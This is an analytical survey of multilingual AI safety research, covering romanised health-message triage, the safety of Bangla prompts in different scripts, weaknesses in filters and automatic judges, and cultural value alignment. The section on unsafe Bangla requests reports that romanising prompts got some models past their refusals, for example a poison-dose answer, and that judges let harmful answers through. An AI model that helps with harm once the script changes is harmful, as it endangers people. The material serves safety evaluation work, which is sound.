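### Sorting health messages

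In *Script Gap*, Khullar, Desai and colleagues (2025) studied 3,153 WhatsApp messages that mothers, pregnant women and carers had sent to an Indian maternal health charity. The messages were in English, Nepali and five Indian languages. Senders used Latin letters in 702 of the 860 Hindi messages and 383 of the 523 Telugu messages, but the native script was more common in Kannada, Marathi and Nepali.

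Eight models sorted each message as an emergency, a non-emergency or too unclear to judge. The researchers compared the results with human labels using weighted F1, a score out of 100 that counts both missed cases and false alarms in each category. The five best models scored 1 to 8 points lower on romanised messages than on native-script ones. Nepali had the largest gaps, up to 24 points. Sarvam-M, a model built for Indian languages, also scored nearly 7 points lower on romanised messages.

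The table gives the average results for four of the best models, in percent.

| Human label | Model's label | Native script | Romanised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency | Emergency | 66.8 | 65.4 |
| Emergency | Non-emergency | 21.2 | 15.3 |
| Emergency | Unclear | 11.9 | 19.4 |
| Non-emergency | Non-emergency | 83.4 | 67.4 |
| Non-emergency | Emergency | 3.8 | 7.4 |
| Non-emergency | Unclear | 12.8 | 25.2 |

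The models caught almost the same share of emergencies in romanised text, and they dismissed fewer emergencies as harmless. Most of the loss in performance came from ordinary questions that the models called unclear. One woman wrote in romanised Hindi, "8 month kya kuch krna chaiye ky ni krna chaiye", asking what to do and what to avoid in the eighth month. GPT-4o recognised this as a general inquiry but labelled it unclear, while it labelled a similar question in Marathi script a non-emergency. The models missed a third of the emergencies in either script, which is a more serious problem than the difference between scripts.

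Khullar and colleagues estimate that the gap could cause nearly 2 million extra errors at this one charity. They multiply the 41 million people its programmes have reached by the share of messages that are romanised (56%) and the average loss (8.6%). This assumes that everyone the charity has reached since 2014 sends a message. The 56% comes from a sample chosen to cover all the languages, so it may not match the charity's real traffic.

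People who romanise might also ask different questions from those who don't. To control for this, the researchers had GPT-4o translate 453 health prompts, which doctors had already sorted by urgency, into both scripts of each language. Scores on the romanised versions were still 5.4 points lower on average.

They then used an automatic judge to assess, from the written reasoning of one model, Qwen3 32B, whether it had understood the romanised messages it misclassified. The table gives the percentage of these errors in which the judge found that it had.

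| Language | Real messages | Translated prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 72.6 | 91.8 |
| Punjabi | 46.6 | 82.0 |
| Marathi | 38.7 | 66.5 |
| Nepali | 34.4 | 61.5 |
| Telugu | 26.1 | 30.9 |
| Kannada | 19.4 | 30.5 |

The researchers emphasise that models often understand the symptoms and still choose the wrong category, but on real messages this was the usual failure only in Hindi. In Telugu and Kannada, the model mostly hadn't understood the message. Some of the gap remained even among translated prompts that the model understood in both scripts, with the romanised versions scoring almost 4 points lower.

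Converting the romanised messages back to their native scripts recovered most of the loss. When GPT-4o did the conversion, its own score rose from 75.9 to 80.1 and Qwen3 80B's rose from 70.5 to 78.0. Both models scored about 78 on messages users had typed in native script. But when GPT-4o had to convert every message and then reason about it before choosing a category, the share of romanised emergencies it caught fell from 64.3% to 51.7%. Using this procedure only for messages it had first called unclear raised the share to 69.3%. A health service that converts every message could therefore improve its average score while missing more emergencies.

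### Unsafe requests in Bangla

Kabir and colleagues tested whether models recognise unsafe requests in different written forms. They prepared 2,049 Bangla prompts, 1,351 of them unsafe, in Bangla script, romanised and code-mixed versions. Six models labelled each prompt as safe, offensive, harmful or severe. The table gives the percentage of unsafe prompts that each model labelled safe.

| Model | Bangla script | Code-mixed | Romanised |
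|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 47.4 | 47.3 | 49.1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 50.2 | 46.8 | 60.7 |
| Command A+ | 49.2 | 57.9 | 87.8 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 51.8 | 55.5 | 61.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 35.8 | 37.7 | 54.4 |
| TigerLLM | 47.6 | 49.6 | 67.4 |
| Average | 47.0 | 49.1 | 63.4 |

The 47.0% average for Bangla script is probably too high. The researchers assigned labels by category without checking each prompt, so everything that one source filed under "mental health" counts as harmful. Offensive remarks that ask for no help also count as unsafe. These choices affect all three versions equally, so the rise to 63.4% is better evidence than either percentage alone.

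Gemma 4 was the only model whose overall accuracy didn't change significantly in either of the other forms. A translation program based on Gemma produced the romanised prompts, so their spelling may have suited Gemma 4 unusually well, though nobody has tested this.

Code-mixing made little difference, but the test was unlike most real code-mixing. A program replaced about 40% of the words with English, Hindi or Urdu ones in their own scripts and left the rest in Bangla script. The question about how to ask the seller for help became "seller কাছে কীভাবে for চাইব?", with "for" where "help" belonged. We can therefore infer little from the result about messages such as "kivabe seller er kache help chaibo?", which are both romanised and mixed.

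The models responded appropriately to 78.3% of unsafe prompts in Bangla script, 77.0% of code-mixed ones and 68.0% of romanised ones. For example, GPT-4.1 mini refused to say how much poison would kill a fox when asked in Bangla script, but gave a quantity when the question was romanised.

On average, though, romanisation didn't increase harmful help, because the models changed in opposite directions. GPT-4.1 mini helped with 53.0% of the harmful and severe requests when they were romanised, up from 44.2%, and Gemma, Llama and Claude also helped more often. Command A+ helped less often, falling from 32.0% to 17.8%, and TigerLLM fell from 39.8% to 21.9%. These two also gave far fewer appropriate answers to offensive prompts that deserved a reply, so they probably didn't understand the romanised text. A test that counted only harmful answers would make them look safer, as it would the small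 models that couldn't follow requests in Igbo.

### Fewer tokens, worse answers

Models can do worse with romanised text than with the same text in a South Asian script, even though the romanised version usually needs fewer tokens. Jawad, Jim and colleagues (2026) found this in *5-DIALECTS-BN*. They collected 6,000 sentences in five regional dialects of Bangla, such as those of Sylhet and Chittagong, and had models translate a sample into English from both Bangla script and Latin letters. They scored the translations with BLEU, which measures on a scale of 0 to 100 how many words and short phrases match a human translation.

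| Model | Romanised tokens per 100 in Bangla script | BLEU, Bangla script | BLEU, romanised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 34 | 42.5 | 26.9 |
| Mistral 7B | 39 | 16.2 | 7.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | 79 | 38.4 | 26.4 |
| Gemma 4 4B | 100 | 31.9 | 21.1 |

Llama needed a third as many tokens for the romanised sentences but lost more than a third of its score. A low token count means that the tokenizer's pieces are long, but the model may not have learned what they mean in Bangla. For instance, the tokenizer could split "kache" ("near") into *k* and *ache*, and *ache* would mostly have appeared in English text about pain.

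Jawad and colleagues mainly blame lost information, because everyday romanised spelling doesn't distinguish some Bangla vowels and consonants. To test this, they converted the romanised sentences back into Bangla script with fixed rules, but the translations didn't improve. However, the rules restored at most 14% of the sentences exactly and got roughly one character in six wrong, so the models were translating badly misspelled Bangla. The experiment shows that fixed rules can't recover the original spelling, though GPT-4o's success with the health messages suggests that a reader who uses context often can.

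Another of their experiments suggests that lost information is not the explanation. They repeated the translations with two formal schemes, ITRANS and ISO 15919, which keep distinctions that everyday spelling drops. The table gives chrF++, a score that compares short sequences of letters as well as words.

| Model | Bangla script | Everyday spelling | ITRANS | ISO 15919 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62.2 | 57.6 | 53.3 | 58.0 |
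| GPT-4o mini | 50.2 | 43.2 | 28.5 | 30.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 29.0 | 23.0 | 14.8 | 16.9 |

GPT-4o mini and Mistral did much worse with the formal schemes, presumably because few people write Bangla that way online. If lost information were the main problem, the models should have done better with these schemes.

The study also reports that the gap remains after models train on 160 examples per dialect. That result is hard to trust, because each of the four models' average BLEU scores falls by exactly 12.0 points between the two scripts, and separate measurements are very unlikely to agree so closely.

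### Models trained on romanised text

A more direct way to measure lost information is to train a model on romanised text from the start. In *One Script Instead of Hundreds?*, Ebing, Keller and Glavaš (2026) trained small models on the same documents, either in their original script or in Latin letters. They used two romanisation programs, one that produces only plain letters and one that uses accents and other marks to keep more distinctions. The models label text rather than write it. The table shows how many points the average score on five tasks changed compared with the model trained on the original script.

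| Language | Plain letters | Letters with marks |
|---|---|---|
| Arabic | +0.4 | 0.0 |
| Hindi | −0.3 | −0.1 |
| Russian | −0.2 | +0.2 |
| Japanese | −3.2 | −1.3 |
| Chinese | −4.3 | −2.1 |

The changes in Arabic, Hindi and Russian were too small to distinguish from chance. Vietnamese, which already uses Latin letters, lost almost nothing when the program removed its tone marks. Chinese and Japanese lost more because many of their characters share a sound. In plain letters, for example, both 花 ("flower") and 化 ("change") become "hua". Most of this loss was in tasks that label individual words or characters, where there is less context to resolve the ambiguity.

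Kabir and colleagues ran a similar experiment, training a small safety classifier on different written forms of the same prompts. The scores are out of 100.

| Training text | Tested on Bangla script | Tested on romanised text |
|---|---|---|
| Bangla script only | 87.2 | 39.4 |
| Romanised only | 44.7 | 80.2 |
| Bangla script, romanised and code-mixed | 87.8 | 84.4 |

A classifier trained only on Bangla script was nearly useless on romanised prompts, but training on all three forms raised its score from 39.4 to 84.4. The remaining 3.4-point gap is a rough upper limit on how much lost information could affect the score in this test. The classifier had an advantage because its starting model had already been trained on pairs of native and romanised text.

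Pant and colleagues trained three small models on 9,000 romanised Nepali examples. Before training, between 54% and 92% of the models' answers looked like English. After it, their answers' overlap with the reference answers more than doubled. Some of this gain must come from learning to follow instructions, which the models hadn't previously been trained to do. Gemma 2 2B, whose tokenizer split romanised words least, did worst on every measure, but it was also the smallest model and had the least pretraining.

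### Lost information or too little training?

The main reason models do worse on romanised text seems to be that they are trained on too little of it. Models trained on romanised Hindi, Arabic or Russian do about as well as models trained on the original scripts, so romanisation must preserve nearly all the information these tasks require. Lost information matters more in Chinese and Japanese, and it may also matter in very short messages with little context.

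The differences between Indian languages fit this explanation. *The Invisible Gap* (Sharma, Meesala and colleagues, 2026) asked four models to rewrite 142 English questions and answers in romanised Hindi, Telugu and Kannada. All four did best in Hindi on an automatic measure of meaning. Gemini 2.5 Flash mistakenly used native script in 16.9% of its Telugu answers and 5.6% of its Hindi ones. Qwen3.5 35B left 16.2% of its Kannada answers in English, compared with 2.8% of its Hindi ones. GPT-5.5 made almost no mistakes of either kind. The paper attributes Hindi's advantage to romanised Hindi being much more common in public text collections, but it gives no counts.

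Unfamiliar spelling is partly the same problem. People spell romanised words freely, which divides an already small amount of text among many versions of each word, so a model may have seen "kibhabe" often and "kivabe" rarely. The training experiments can't show how much this matters, because all their romanised text came from programs, which spell far more regularly than people do. A model that handles "kibhabe" after such training might still have trouble with "kivabe" or "krna chaiye". Developers could generate several spellings of each sentence from existing native-script text, train on them, and then test the model on messages that people typed themselves.

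## Do content filters and automatic judges work outside English?

Even if an assistant understands "kivabe" and "krna chaiye", a content filter may stop the message before the assistant receives it. Filters are usually much smaller models than assistants, and developers train them separately, so a filter can be weaker in a language than the assistant behind it. Researchers use similar models as automatic judges to label the answers in safety tests. If a judge is less accurate in Telugu than in English, the test may show a false difference in safety between the two languages or miss a real one.

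### Two kinds of error

A stricter filter usually lets through fewer harmful texts but blocks more harmless ones. According to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), Alibaba's filter Qwen3Guard labels text as safe, controversial or unsafe, so each service can choose how strict to be by blocking only unsafe text or controversial text too.

A high detection rate doesn't prove that a filter works. In their full report on the government institutes' test of agents, Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, mention that a small filter called Granite Guardian flagged every Persian fraud prompt and 96.5% of the Persian prompts about leaking data. But a filter that blocked every message would score 100% on both. Testers therefore often use F1, which takes both errors into account:

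F1 = 2pr / (p + r)

Here *r* is the share of harmful texts that the filter flags, and *p* is the share of flagged texts that are harmful. Scores usually run from 0 to 100. If half the texts are harmful, a filter that flags everything gets 67, so a score in the 60s may mean very little.

### Claimed languages and measured accuracy

*PolyGuard* (Kumar, Jain et al., 2025) describes a filter for 17 languages. Of its 1.91 million training examples, 1.47 million are machine translations of an English dataset, and each translation keeps the label of its English original. GPT-4o labelled the rest, which come from real conversations with chatbots, so any mistakes it made in those languages became part of the filter's training.

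To check the translations, the researchers had three people rate each of 50 examples per language. The majority nearly always gave the English version and its translation the same verdict on whether the text was harmful. But the raters often disagreed about what counts as harmful. Their agreement score was 0.46, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Checking translations also can't show what the training data lacks, such as insults that exist only in Thai.

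Qwen3Guard's makers claim that the filter supports 119 languages. Chinese and English make up 48.5% of its 1.19 million training examples, and 11 other named languages make up most of the rest. All the remaining languages share 5.64%, or about 67,000 examples. The developers translated their data into only 15 other languages, so most of the 119 probably have few safety examples or none. For these, the filter depends on what the underlying Qwen3 model learned about the language in pretraining. This can work, as *TWGuard* (2026), a study of a filter adapted for Taiwan, notes that some filters can detect harmful Mandarin prompts although their makers don't claim to support Mandarin.

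The table gives F1 scores for the main version of PolyGuard on four tests from other researchers.

| Test | English | Other languages |
|---|---|---|
| RTP-LX | 91.3 | 83.2 |
| MultiJail | 93.9 | 86.4 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 74.4 | 69.5 |
| XSafety | 72.1 | 35.3 |

The test itself partly explains PolyGuard's drop on XSafety, since most of the other filters also lost about half their score or more. Kumar and colleagues suggest that PolyGuard is poorly suited to XSafety's short prompts.

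On RTP-LX, a test of toxic text, *OpenGuardrails* (2025) reports that the largest Qwen3Guard scores 91.5 in English, 75.2 in Indonesian and 83.6 in the languages the paper doesn't list separately. WildGuard, a filter trained on the English dataset that PolyGuard's makers translated, scores 93.9 in English but only 17.3 in Arabic. The paper promotes a competing filter, and its table has two different sets of scores for one version of Qwen3Guard, so small differences between scores mean little. But WildGuard's drop in Arabic is too large to dismiss. Translated examples therefore seem much better than none, although PolyGuard also started from a model that could handle more languages.

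### Words and conduct

Sabadin and colleagues argue that filters miss harmful messages and block harmless ones for the same reason. Filters learn which words and phrases tend to appear in harmful text, but harm depends on what a message does. In their example, a filter that reads only the message can't tell whether "don't tell your mum about our chats" comes from an unknown adult who may be grooming a 13-year-old or from an older brother planning a surprise present.

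Whether a word is offensive can also depend on the country. In South Africa, "Coloured" is the usual name for a large population group and a category in the national census. In Britain and the United States, many people find the word insulting when it refers to a Black person. A filter that always blocks the word would stop a South African from asking about her own community's history, but allowing it everywhere would let the insult through.

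Qwen3Guard's developers paired harmful requests with similar harmless ones, such as how to make a bomb and how to make a cake, so that the filter wouldn't associate "make" with danger. But a filter can still classify both requests correctly from the words "bomb" and "cake" alone.

Sabadin and colleagues tested existing filters on short statements that native speakers had written or checked in 11 languages. Some were hateful but contained no slurs or swear words. Others were harmless but looked hateful, for example because they quoted an insult to condemn it. The table gives the results, in percent, for PolyGuard and the larger of two Qwen3Guard models in six of the languages.

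| Language | Harmless text flagged, Qwen3Guard | Harmless text flagged, PolyGuard | Hate missed, Qwen3Guard | Hate missed, PolyGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 26.2 | 60.7 | 8.6 | 0.7 |
| Spanish | 30.5 | 63.5 | 9.3 | 4.3 |
| Polish | 31.1 | 63.9 | 18.6 | 2.9 |
| Mandarin | 23.0 | 61.2 | 24.3 | 5.7 |
| Arabic | 28.7 | 69.0 | 63.4 | 15.9 |
| Hindi (romanised) | 19.9 | 56.7 | 77.1 | 40.0 |

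PolyGuard flagged more harmless statements in Arabic than in any other language, and it missed more hate in Arabic than in any language except romanised Hindi. It would therefore silence Arabic speakers more often, and protect them less, than speakers of most other languages. Both filters flagged harmless text least often in romanised Hindi, so a report that covered only this error would make Hindi speakers look the best served, even though PolyGuard missed the most hate in romanised Hindi.

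In English, the filters' AUC for telling the hateful statements from the harmless ones was 0.84 for Qwen3Guard and 0.87 for PolyGuard, compared with 0.99 on a similar measure for people. In Arabic both filters scored 0.59, and in romanised Hindi both scored 0.54, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. Native speakers scored 0.86 in Arabic and 0.92 in romanised Hindi. Using the larger Qwen3Guard instead of the smallest raised the average from 0.65 to 0.81 in the other nine languages, but only from 0.55 to 0.59 in Arabic and not at all in romanised Hindi.

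Qwen3Guard's training data has more Arabic (4.7%) than Spanish (2.7%), so a shortage of safety examples doesn't explain the Arabic result. The Arabic statements may have been harder, since writers composed the statements separately in each language. PolyGuard's training data includes Hindi, but probably mostly in Devanagari, which would explain why the model did so badly on Hindi in Latin letters.

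The results show clearly that these filters often can't separate hateful statements from harmless lookalikes. They are weaker evidence that vocabulary is the reason, because a filter that processes romanised Hindi poorly would also fail. The researchers also used both filters to moderate hate speech, though they are meant to check requests to an assistant. The paper's larger claim, that a filter trained to recognise conduct would serve languages more equally, remains untested. Sabadin and colleagues know of no public test in any language that pairs harmful and harmless versions of scams, coercion or grooming. All three researchers have a declared interest, since they founded or advise a company that builds detectors of harmful behaviour.

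### How often judges disagree with people

In the government institutes' test of agents, two language models judged whether each agent had behaved safely. Seah and colleagues report that one judge disagreed with the human annotators in about 23% of cases (15% to 36%, depending on the language) and the other in about 28% (23% to 41%). Disagreement was generally highest in Telugu, Hindi and Swahili, while the rates for French were close to those for English. The second judge's developer claims support only for English.

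The judges were usually more lenient than people, but in Mandarin both judges were stricter than people. The direction could also vary by topic within a language. In Persian, the second judge was mostly too lenient about fraud, but slightly more often too strict than too lenient about leaked data.

Some disagreements were about the task itself. When a user asked an agent to move money out of stolen accounts, both judges considered the request harmless. In other cases the judge recognised the harm but excused the agent, for example when it had started the task and then paused to ask a question. The French institute pointed out that testers already know which tasks are harmful, and it designed instructions that don't ask the judge to work this out.

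The judge in the institutes' earlier test of chat answers did better. Vij and colleagues report that it disagreed with human annotators on 18.9% of labels in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin, and on no more than 5% in four languages, including English and Swahili. Annotators in the chat test could see the judge's label before choosing their own, which may have influenced them and may explain part of the difference between the two tests. In the test of agents, the institutes kept the judges' labels on a separate sheet.

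The chat judge's most common mistake was to accept a harmful answer because it began with a warning. One user had a lock of a named man's hair and asked if it could be used for a DNA test. The model gave practical advice and recommended consulting a lawyer. The judge accepted this answer, but the annotators thought it encouraged the user.

The judge also missed many refusals. In Persian it usually missed them unless they came at the start of the answer, and Persian refusals often come later. In Japanese it recognised only 67 of one model's 152 refusals. A researcher who relied on this judge could conclude that the models refuse less often in Persian or Japanese, when they may only be refusing less directly.

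Human labels aren't perfect either. Four Korean reviewers disagreed about several answers, and some changed their minds on a second reading. Many languages had only one annotator. A 5% disagreement rate might therefore be about as good as two people would manage, but 36% is probably worse.

### How a judge creates or hides a gap

A judge's errors affect a comparison between languages when they are more common in one language than in another. The rate of harmful answers that a test reports is:

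reported rate = h(1 − m) + (1 − h)f

Suppose 20% of a model's answers are harmful in both English and Telugu, and an automatic judge wrongly flags 2% of the harmless ones in each language. If the judge misses 10% of the harmful answers in English and 50% in Telugu, it will flag 19.6% of all answers in English and 11.6% in Telugu. The model will look safer in Telugu even though the real rates are the same. If the real Telugu rate is 35%, the judge will flag 18.8% of all Telugu answers, which is so close to the English figure that it nearly hides the 15-point gap.

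In Japanese, the chat judge missed about half of the answers that human annotators found unacceptable (40 of 81 from one model and 19 of 30 from the other). It never rejected an answer that the annotators accepted. For the first model, it therefore rated 10% of answers unacceptable, while the annotators rated 20% unacceptable.

The Japanese institute also compared human and automatic labels for the two agents. The table shows the percentage of tasks that each agent passed.

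| Tasks | English, people | Japanese, people | English, judge | Japanese, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First agent, harmful requests | 49 | 44 | 66 | 58 |
| First agent, hidden instructions to leak data | 84 | 76 | 28 | 28 |
| Second agent, harmless requests | 28 | 35 | 72 | 48 |

For harmful requests, the judge was too lenient in both languages but still rated the agent slightly safer in English. For hidden instructions, it was far too strict, and the difference between the languages disappeared. For harmless requests, the human ratings favored Japanese by 7 points, but the judge's favored English by 24. The last two rows cover only about 25 tasks per language, so the differences in the human ratings amount to about two tasks and could be chance. Someone relying on the judge, however, would take its 24-point gap as a sign of a serious problem with Japanese.

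Researchers can correct for such errors if native speakers label a sample of the answers in each language. The sample gives estimates of *m* and *f*, and the real rate is then:

h = (reported rate − f) / (1 − m − f)

For Telugu in the second example, this gives (0.188 − 0.02) / 0.48, or 35%. The correction fails when the judge is close to guessing, because the denominator is then close to zero.

Many studies of safety across languages depend on automatic labels. *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing* (2026) used Qwen3Guard to count the unsafe answers of a very small Llama model and found 6 out of 313 in English and 179 in Bengali. The real gap is larger if Qwen3Guard misses more harm in Bengali than in English, and smaller if it mistakes clumsy Bengali for harmful text. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) acknowledges the same problem. Its 24% rate of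 unsafe answers for one group of Yoruba prompts depends on six answers that a program labelled and no Yoruba speaker checked.

### What translation does to a test

Even with a perfect judge, a test can mislead if translation changes the meaning of its questions. In the chat test, an English prompt asked a model to "forge" handwriting, but the Malay version used *menyalin*, which means "copy". A model that helped with the Malay request would seem less safe in Malay, even though the request no longer sounded dishonest.

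Automatic checks of translation quality can miss when a harmful request is no longer harmful after translation. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) reports nearly equal quality scores, from 0.858 to 0.881 out of 1, for harmful prompts translated into five Indian languages. According to the paper, these scores measure accuracy and fluency, not harmfulness, so native speakers also reviewed a small sample.

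Models can also misread foreign names after translation. One prompt asked about a pupil named Atsushi Kuwata at Bunkyo High School in Japan. When it was translated into Telugu, a model read this as "Atmakur Kuvata Bank High School". The model refused to share private information, which was the right response, but it had misread the question. Translation can change a prompt's tone too. The Persian prompts were formal, but Persian speakers might write to a chatbot in informal Persian, which is very different.

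Translators can adapt some details, but only for harms that are already in the original. For the Hindi version of the agent tasks, they replaced the Kenyan payment service M-Pesa with Airtel Money, and some mentions of international bank account numbers with UPI, India's instant payment system. The M-Pesa tasks existed because Kenya had contributed ten fraud tasks of its own, and a test that began with American examples would probably not have included any M-Pesa tasks.

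It isn't clear whether prompts adapted with local details are more dangerous than plain translations. Neuwinger and colleagues compared the two for four models in eight languages. The smaller Apertus model gave harmful answers to adapted prompts more often in every language, but the other three models gave them less often in most languages. Local details might help a strong model recognise a request as harmful. Filters may react differently. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* cites research in which filters built mainly for English became much less accurate once prompts were fully adapted to African languages.

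Translated tests make results easier to compare across languages because every language gets the same questions. But they also favor filters trained on translations. PolyGuard scored 87.1 for harmful requests on its makers' own test, which they translated from the same English collection as most of its training data. That score is weak evidence of how it would handle a threat originally written in Arabic.

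Tests written by native speakers are more realistic, but their difficulty can vary between languages, and other speakers may dispute the writers' labels. In the hate-speech test, French annotators considered 55% of the supposedly harmless lookalikes hateful. Because they often disagreed with the official labels, the annotators scored lower (0.70) than both filters did in French (0.80 for Qwen3Guard and 0.79 for PolyGuard).

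A reasonable compromise is to give native writers in each language the same list of situations, such as a threat, a joke between friends or a request for secrecy, and let them choose the words. The test also has to be large enough. Sabadin and colleagues calculated that if a filter has a true error rate of 10% in each of ten languages, a test with 100 cases per language will show a gap of about 9 points between the best and worst languages by chance. Detecting one language whose true error rate is 10 points higher takes about 200 cases per language, and detecting a 5-point difference takes about 800.

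## Should an assistant's values be the same in every language?

A large, careful test could confirm that Claude is warmer in Hindi than in Russian, but it wouldn't determine whether Anthropic should do anything about it. Anthropic isn't sure how much of this variation is desirable. Claude's constitution, which describes how Anthropic wants Claude to behave, includes values such as warmth, caution and honesty but doesn't specify how they should vary between languages. Anthropic also doesn't know what variation speakers of those languages want.

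Some people want an assistant to have the same values everywhere, and others want it to adapt to the people it talks to. OpenAI's policy lets an assistant vary its manner but not the facts it states.

### Same values, local values or local manners

Piper prefers that assistants have the same values in every language. When an assistant says that a daughter deserves higher education as much as a son does, she thinks the answer is right, whatever most speakers of the language believe. She says people who want a sexist AI can train one themselves. She also wants people to share one reality, which is hard if an assistant praises a government in one language and criticises it in another.

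Piper's argument for giving the same answer in every language is most convincing about facts and basic rights. The maximum dose of paracetamol doesn't depend on the language of the question, and neither does whether a husband may hit his wife. The argument is weaker on questions such as how much adult children owe their parents. Reasonable people disagree about this, and a uniform answer would probably be the usual one in the developers' own countries. Piper accepts that no AI is free of bias and that removing one bias would introduce others.

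The case for adaptation starts from these defaults. *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (2023) compared GPT models with survey answers from many countries and found that the models' values were closest to those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries. People elsewhere never chose these values, and advice that works in Sweden can fail in Bangladesh, where the law and the consequences of defying one's family are different. Pourdavood (2026), in *Does Claude's Constitution Have a Culture?*, argues that Claude's advice should account for these circumstances without endorsing harmful practices.

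In *Living constitutions*, Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues (2026) argue that because companies design their models for use everywhere, without any particular country's laws or democratic traditions in mind, the models are in practice "fully accountable nowhere".

If an assistant's values are adapted to each language, it is hard to choose whose norms to adopt. Every society includes people who suffer under the majority's norms, and they may most need advice from outside their family. Where a government controls much of what people publish, the norms in the training text may also be partly the government's.

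OpenAI takes a middle position. Its *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) says localisation may change ChatGPT's language or tone, but not the substance or balance of the facts it presents. The company also promises people easy access to safety-critical information. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), its public rules for its models, makes an exception when the law requires ChatGPT to leave something out, but ChatGPT must then tell the user what kind of information is missing and why.

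This policy does more to protect facts than to settle disagreements about values. OpenAI also wants localised AI to reflect "cultural norms and values", and an assistant can give a parent very different advice without changing any facts. Under the legal exception, ChatGPT might also omit favourable descriptions of homosexuality in a country that banned them, although users would see a notice.

### Does a language stand for a culture?

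Adapting to the language of a message makes sense only if the language is a good guide to the writer's values, and it often isn't. Vicario and colleagues list the languages that interviewers used in two large international surveys of values. Interviewers used only Arabic in seven countries, from Morocco to Iraq, and only Spanish in twelve. All the interviews in their Indian data were in Hindi, although hundreds of millions of Indians have another first language.

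Many countries also use several languages. In Nigeria, 55% of the interviews were in English, 28% in Hausa, 14% in Yoruba and 3% in Igbo. In Kenya, 86% were in English. An assistant that treated English as a sign of American or British values would misjudge most people in both samples. In Ukraine, 46% of the interviews were in Russian, and few of those people would want an assistant to assume they share Russia's outlook.

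Bilingual people are another problem for this approach. A Nigerian might ask about the same family quarrel in English at work and in Yoruba at home. If the advice changes, the assistant is responding to the language rather than to anything about the user.

Speakers of a language don't all share the same values, even when most of them live in one country. *Multilingual != Multicultural* (Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale, 2025) points out that some Danes oppose abortion, though the subject is much less contentious in Denmark than in the United States. The paper suggests that comparing whole countries may be too simple.

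### Comparing answers with national surveys

If language carried culture into a model, the model's answers in each language should resemble the survey answers of the people who speak it. Vicario and colleagues tested this by asking GPT-4o mini 13 survey questions about whether actions such as tax fraud, divorce or political violence can be justified. They asked each question ten times in every survey language.

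The answers varied with the language, but they matched public opinion best in English-speaking and Western European countries. On homosexuality, abortion, divorce, euthanasia and casual sex, the answers in all languages clustered around values typical of rich Western countries. The paper contradicts itself about whether the model was stricter or more permissive than people outside the West on these questions, so only the clustering is reliable. The model condemned bribery and tax fraud almost everywhere, and more strongly than people did. Its answers on political violence varied more between countries than people's did.

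Part of the lost diversity comes from the design. The model had one set of Arabic answers, so it couldn't have reproduced a difference between Lebanon and Libya no matter how much it knew about the two countries. But an assistant that adapts only to language would have the same limitation.

Rystrøm and colleagues used a less direct method. Without naming a country, they asked three GPT models and three of Google's Gemma models to imagine surveying ten random people about a topic, then compared the share in favour with real survey results. In Dutch, five of the six models matched American opinion better than Dutch opinion. Three leaned towards American opinion in Danish, and none did in Portuguese. Portuguese could stand for Portugal or Brazil, and people in the two countries gave noticeably different survey answers.

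Models with greater skill in a language didn't reliably match its speakers' values more closely. Among the Gemma models, those with better language scores matched more closely in all four languages tested. Among the GPT models, this was true only in English, and in Dutch the models with better scores matched less closely. All the matches were weak, and the models answered inconsistently when asked the same question repeatedly. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

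Rigouts Terryn and Bulté (2026), in *LLMs and Cultural Values*, tested whether naming the culture helps more than changing the language. They gave ten models 63 survey questions in 11 languages, each paired with one country. They either changed only the language or told the model to answer as a person from a given culture, for example as a Turkish person, in Turkish or in English. The table shows how closely the differences between countries in the models' answers matched those in people's answers, averaged over the ten models. A score of 1 means a perfect match and 0 means no relationship.

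| What the questions measured | Local language only | Nationality named, local language | Nationality named, English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individualism | 0.36 | 0.59 | 0.78 |
| Indulgence or restraint | 0.02 | 0.35 | 0.66 |
| Long-term orientation | 0.14 | 0.23 | 0.38 |
| Drive for achievement | −0.07 | 0.06 | 0.37 |

Naming the nationality worked much better than changing the language, and on these measures it worked best in English. However, a model can get the differences between countries right and still be far from each country's actual views. Whatever the prompt, all ten models, including the Chinese ones, leaned towards the values of the Netherlands, Germany, the United States and Japan.

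Naming a nationality can also produce caricatures. Rigouts Terryn and Bulté report that Llama sometimes began its answers with "Comrade" when answering as a Russian. Gemini's response as a Dutch person described wanting to lead bicycle tours past windmills and cheese factories.

The surveys are an imperfect standard. The official German version of a question about casual sex mentions "frequently changing partners", while the Arabic version refers to sex outside marriage, so the two versions don't cover quite the same behaviour. More importantly, surveys measure what people believe, not what they want from an assistant. Someone who shares the majority's view of divorce may still want to hear the other side before leaving a marriage. Rigouts Terryn and Bulté take no position on whether answers should vary with language, because variation can bring a model closer to local opinion but makes it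 less consistent.

### Does Claude's constitution have a culture?

Companies can also state a model's values in writing, which at least lets outsiders examine them. Pourdavood tested whether Claude's written principles favour a particular culture, using 55 survey questions on which countries disagree strongly. Claude Sonnet 4 answered each question five times. It also gave advice on 55 everyday dilemmas based on the same questions, first with no country mentioned and then after a sentence placing the user in each of 12 countries, such as "I'm writing to you from Egypt". Claude itself judged where each piece of advice fell on the survey's scale, and a person who checked 40 of these judgements mostly agreed.

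Claude Sonnet's survey answers correlated at 0.86 with the averages for Germany and 0.85 with those for the Netherlands. The United States came 14th, at 0.77, and Libya came last, at 0.28. A smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, gave nearly the same answers as Sonnet.

Naming a country hardly changed the advice, which stayed at the same point on the scale in 75% of the comparisons. When it moved, it moved towards the named country's views 60% of the time. Only 3.5% of the replies left the matter to the user's own culture or values. This doesn't conflict with the results of Rigouts Terryn and Bulté, who told models to answer as a person from a certain country, which is a different task from advising someone from that country.

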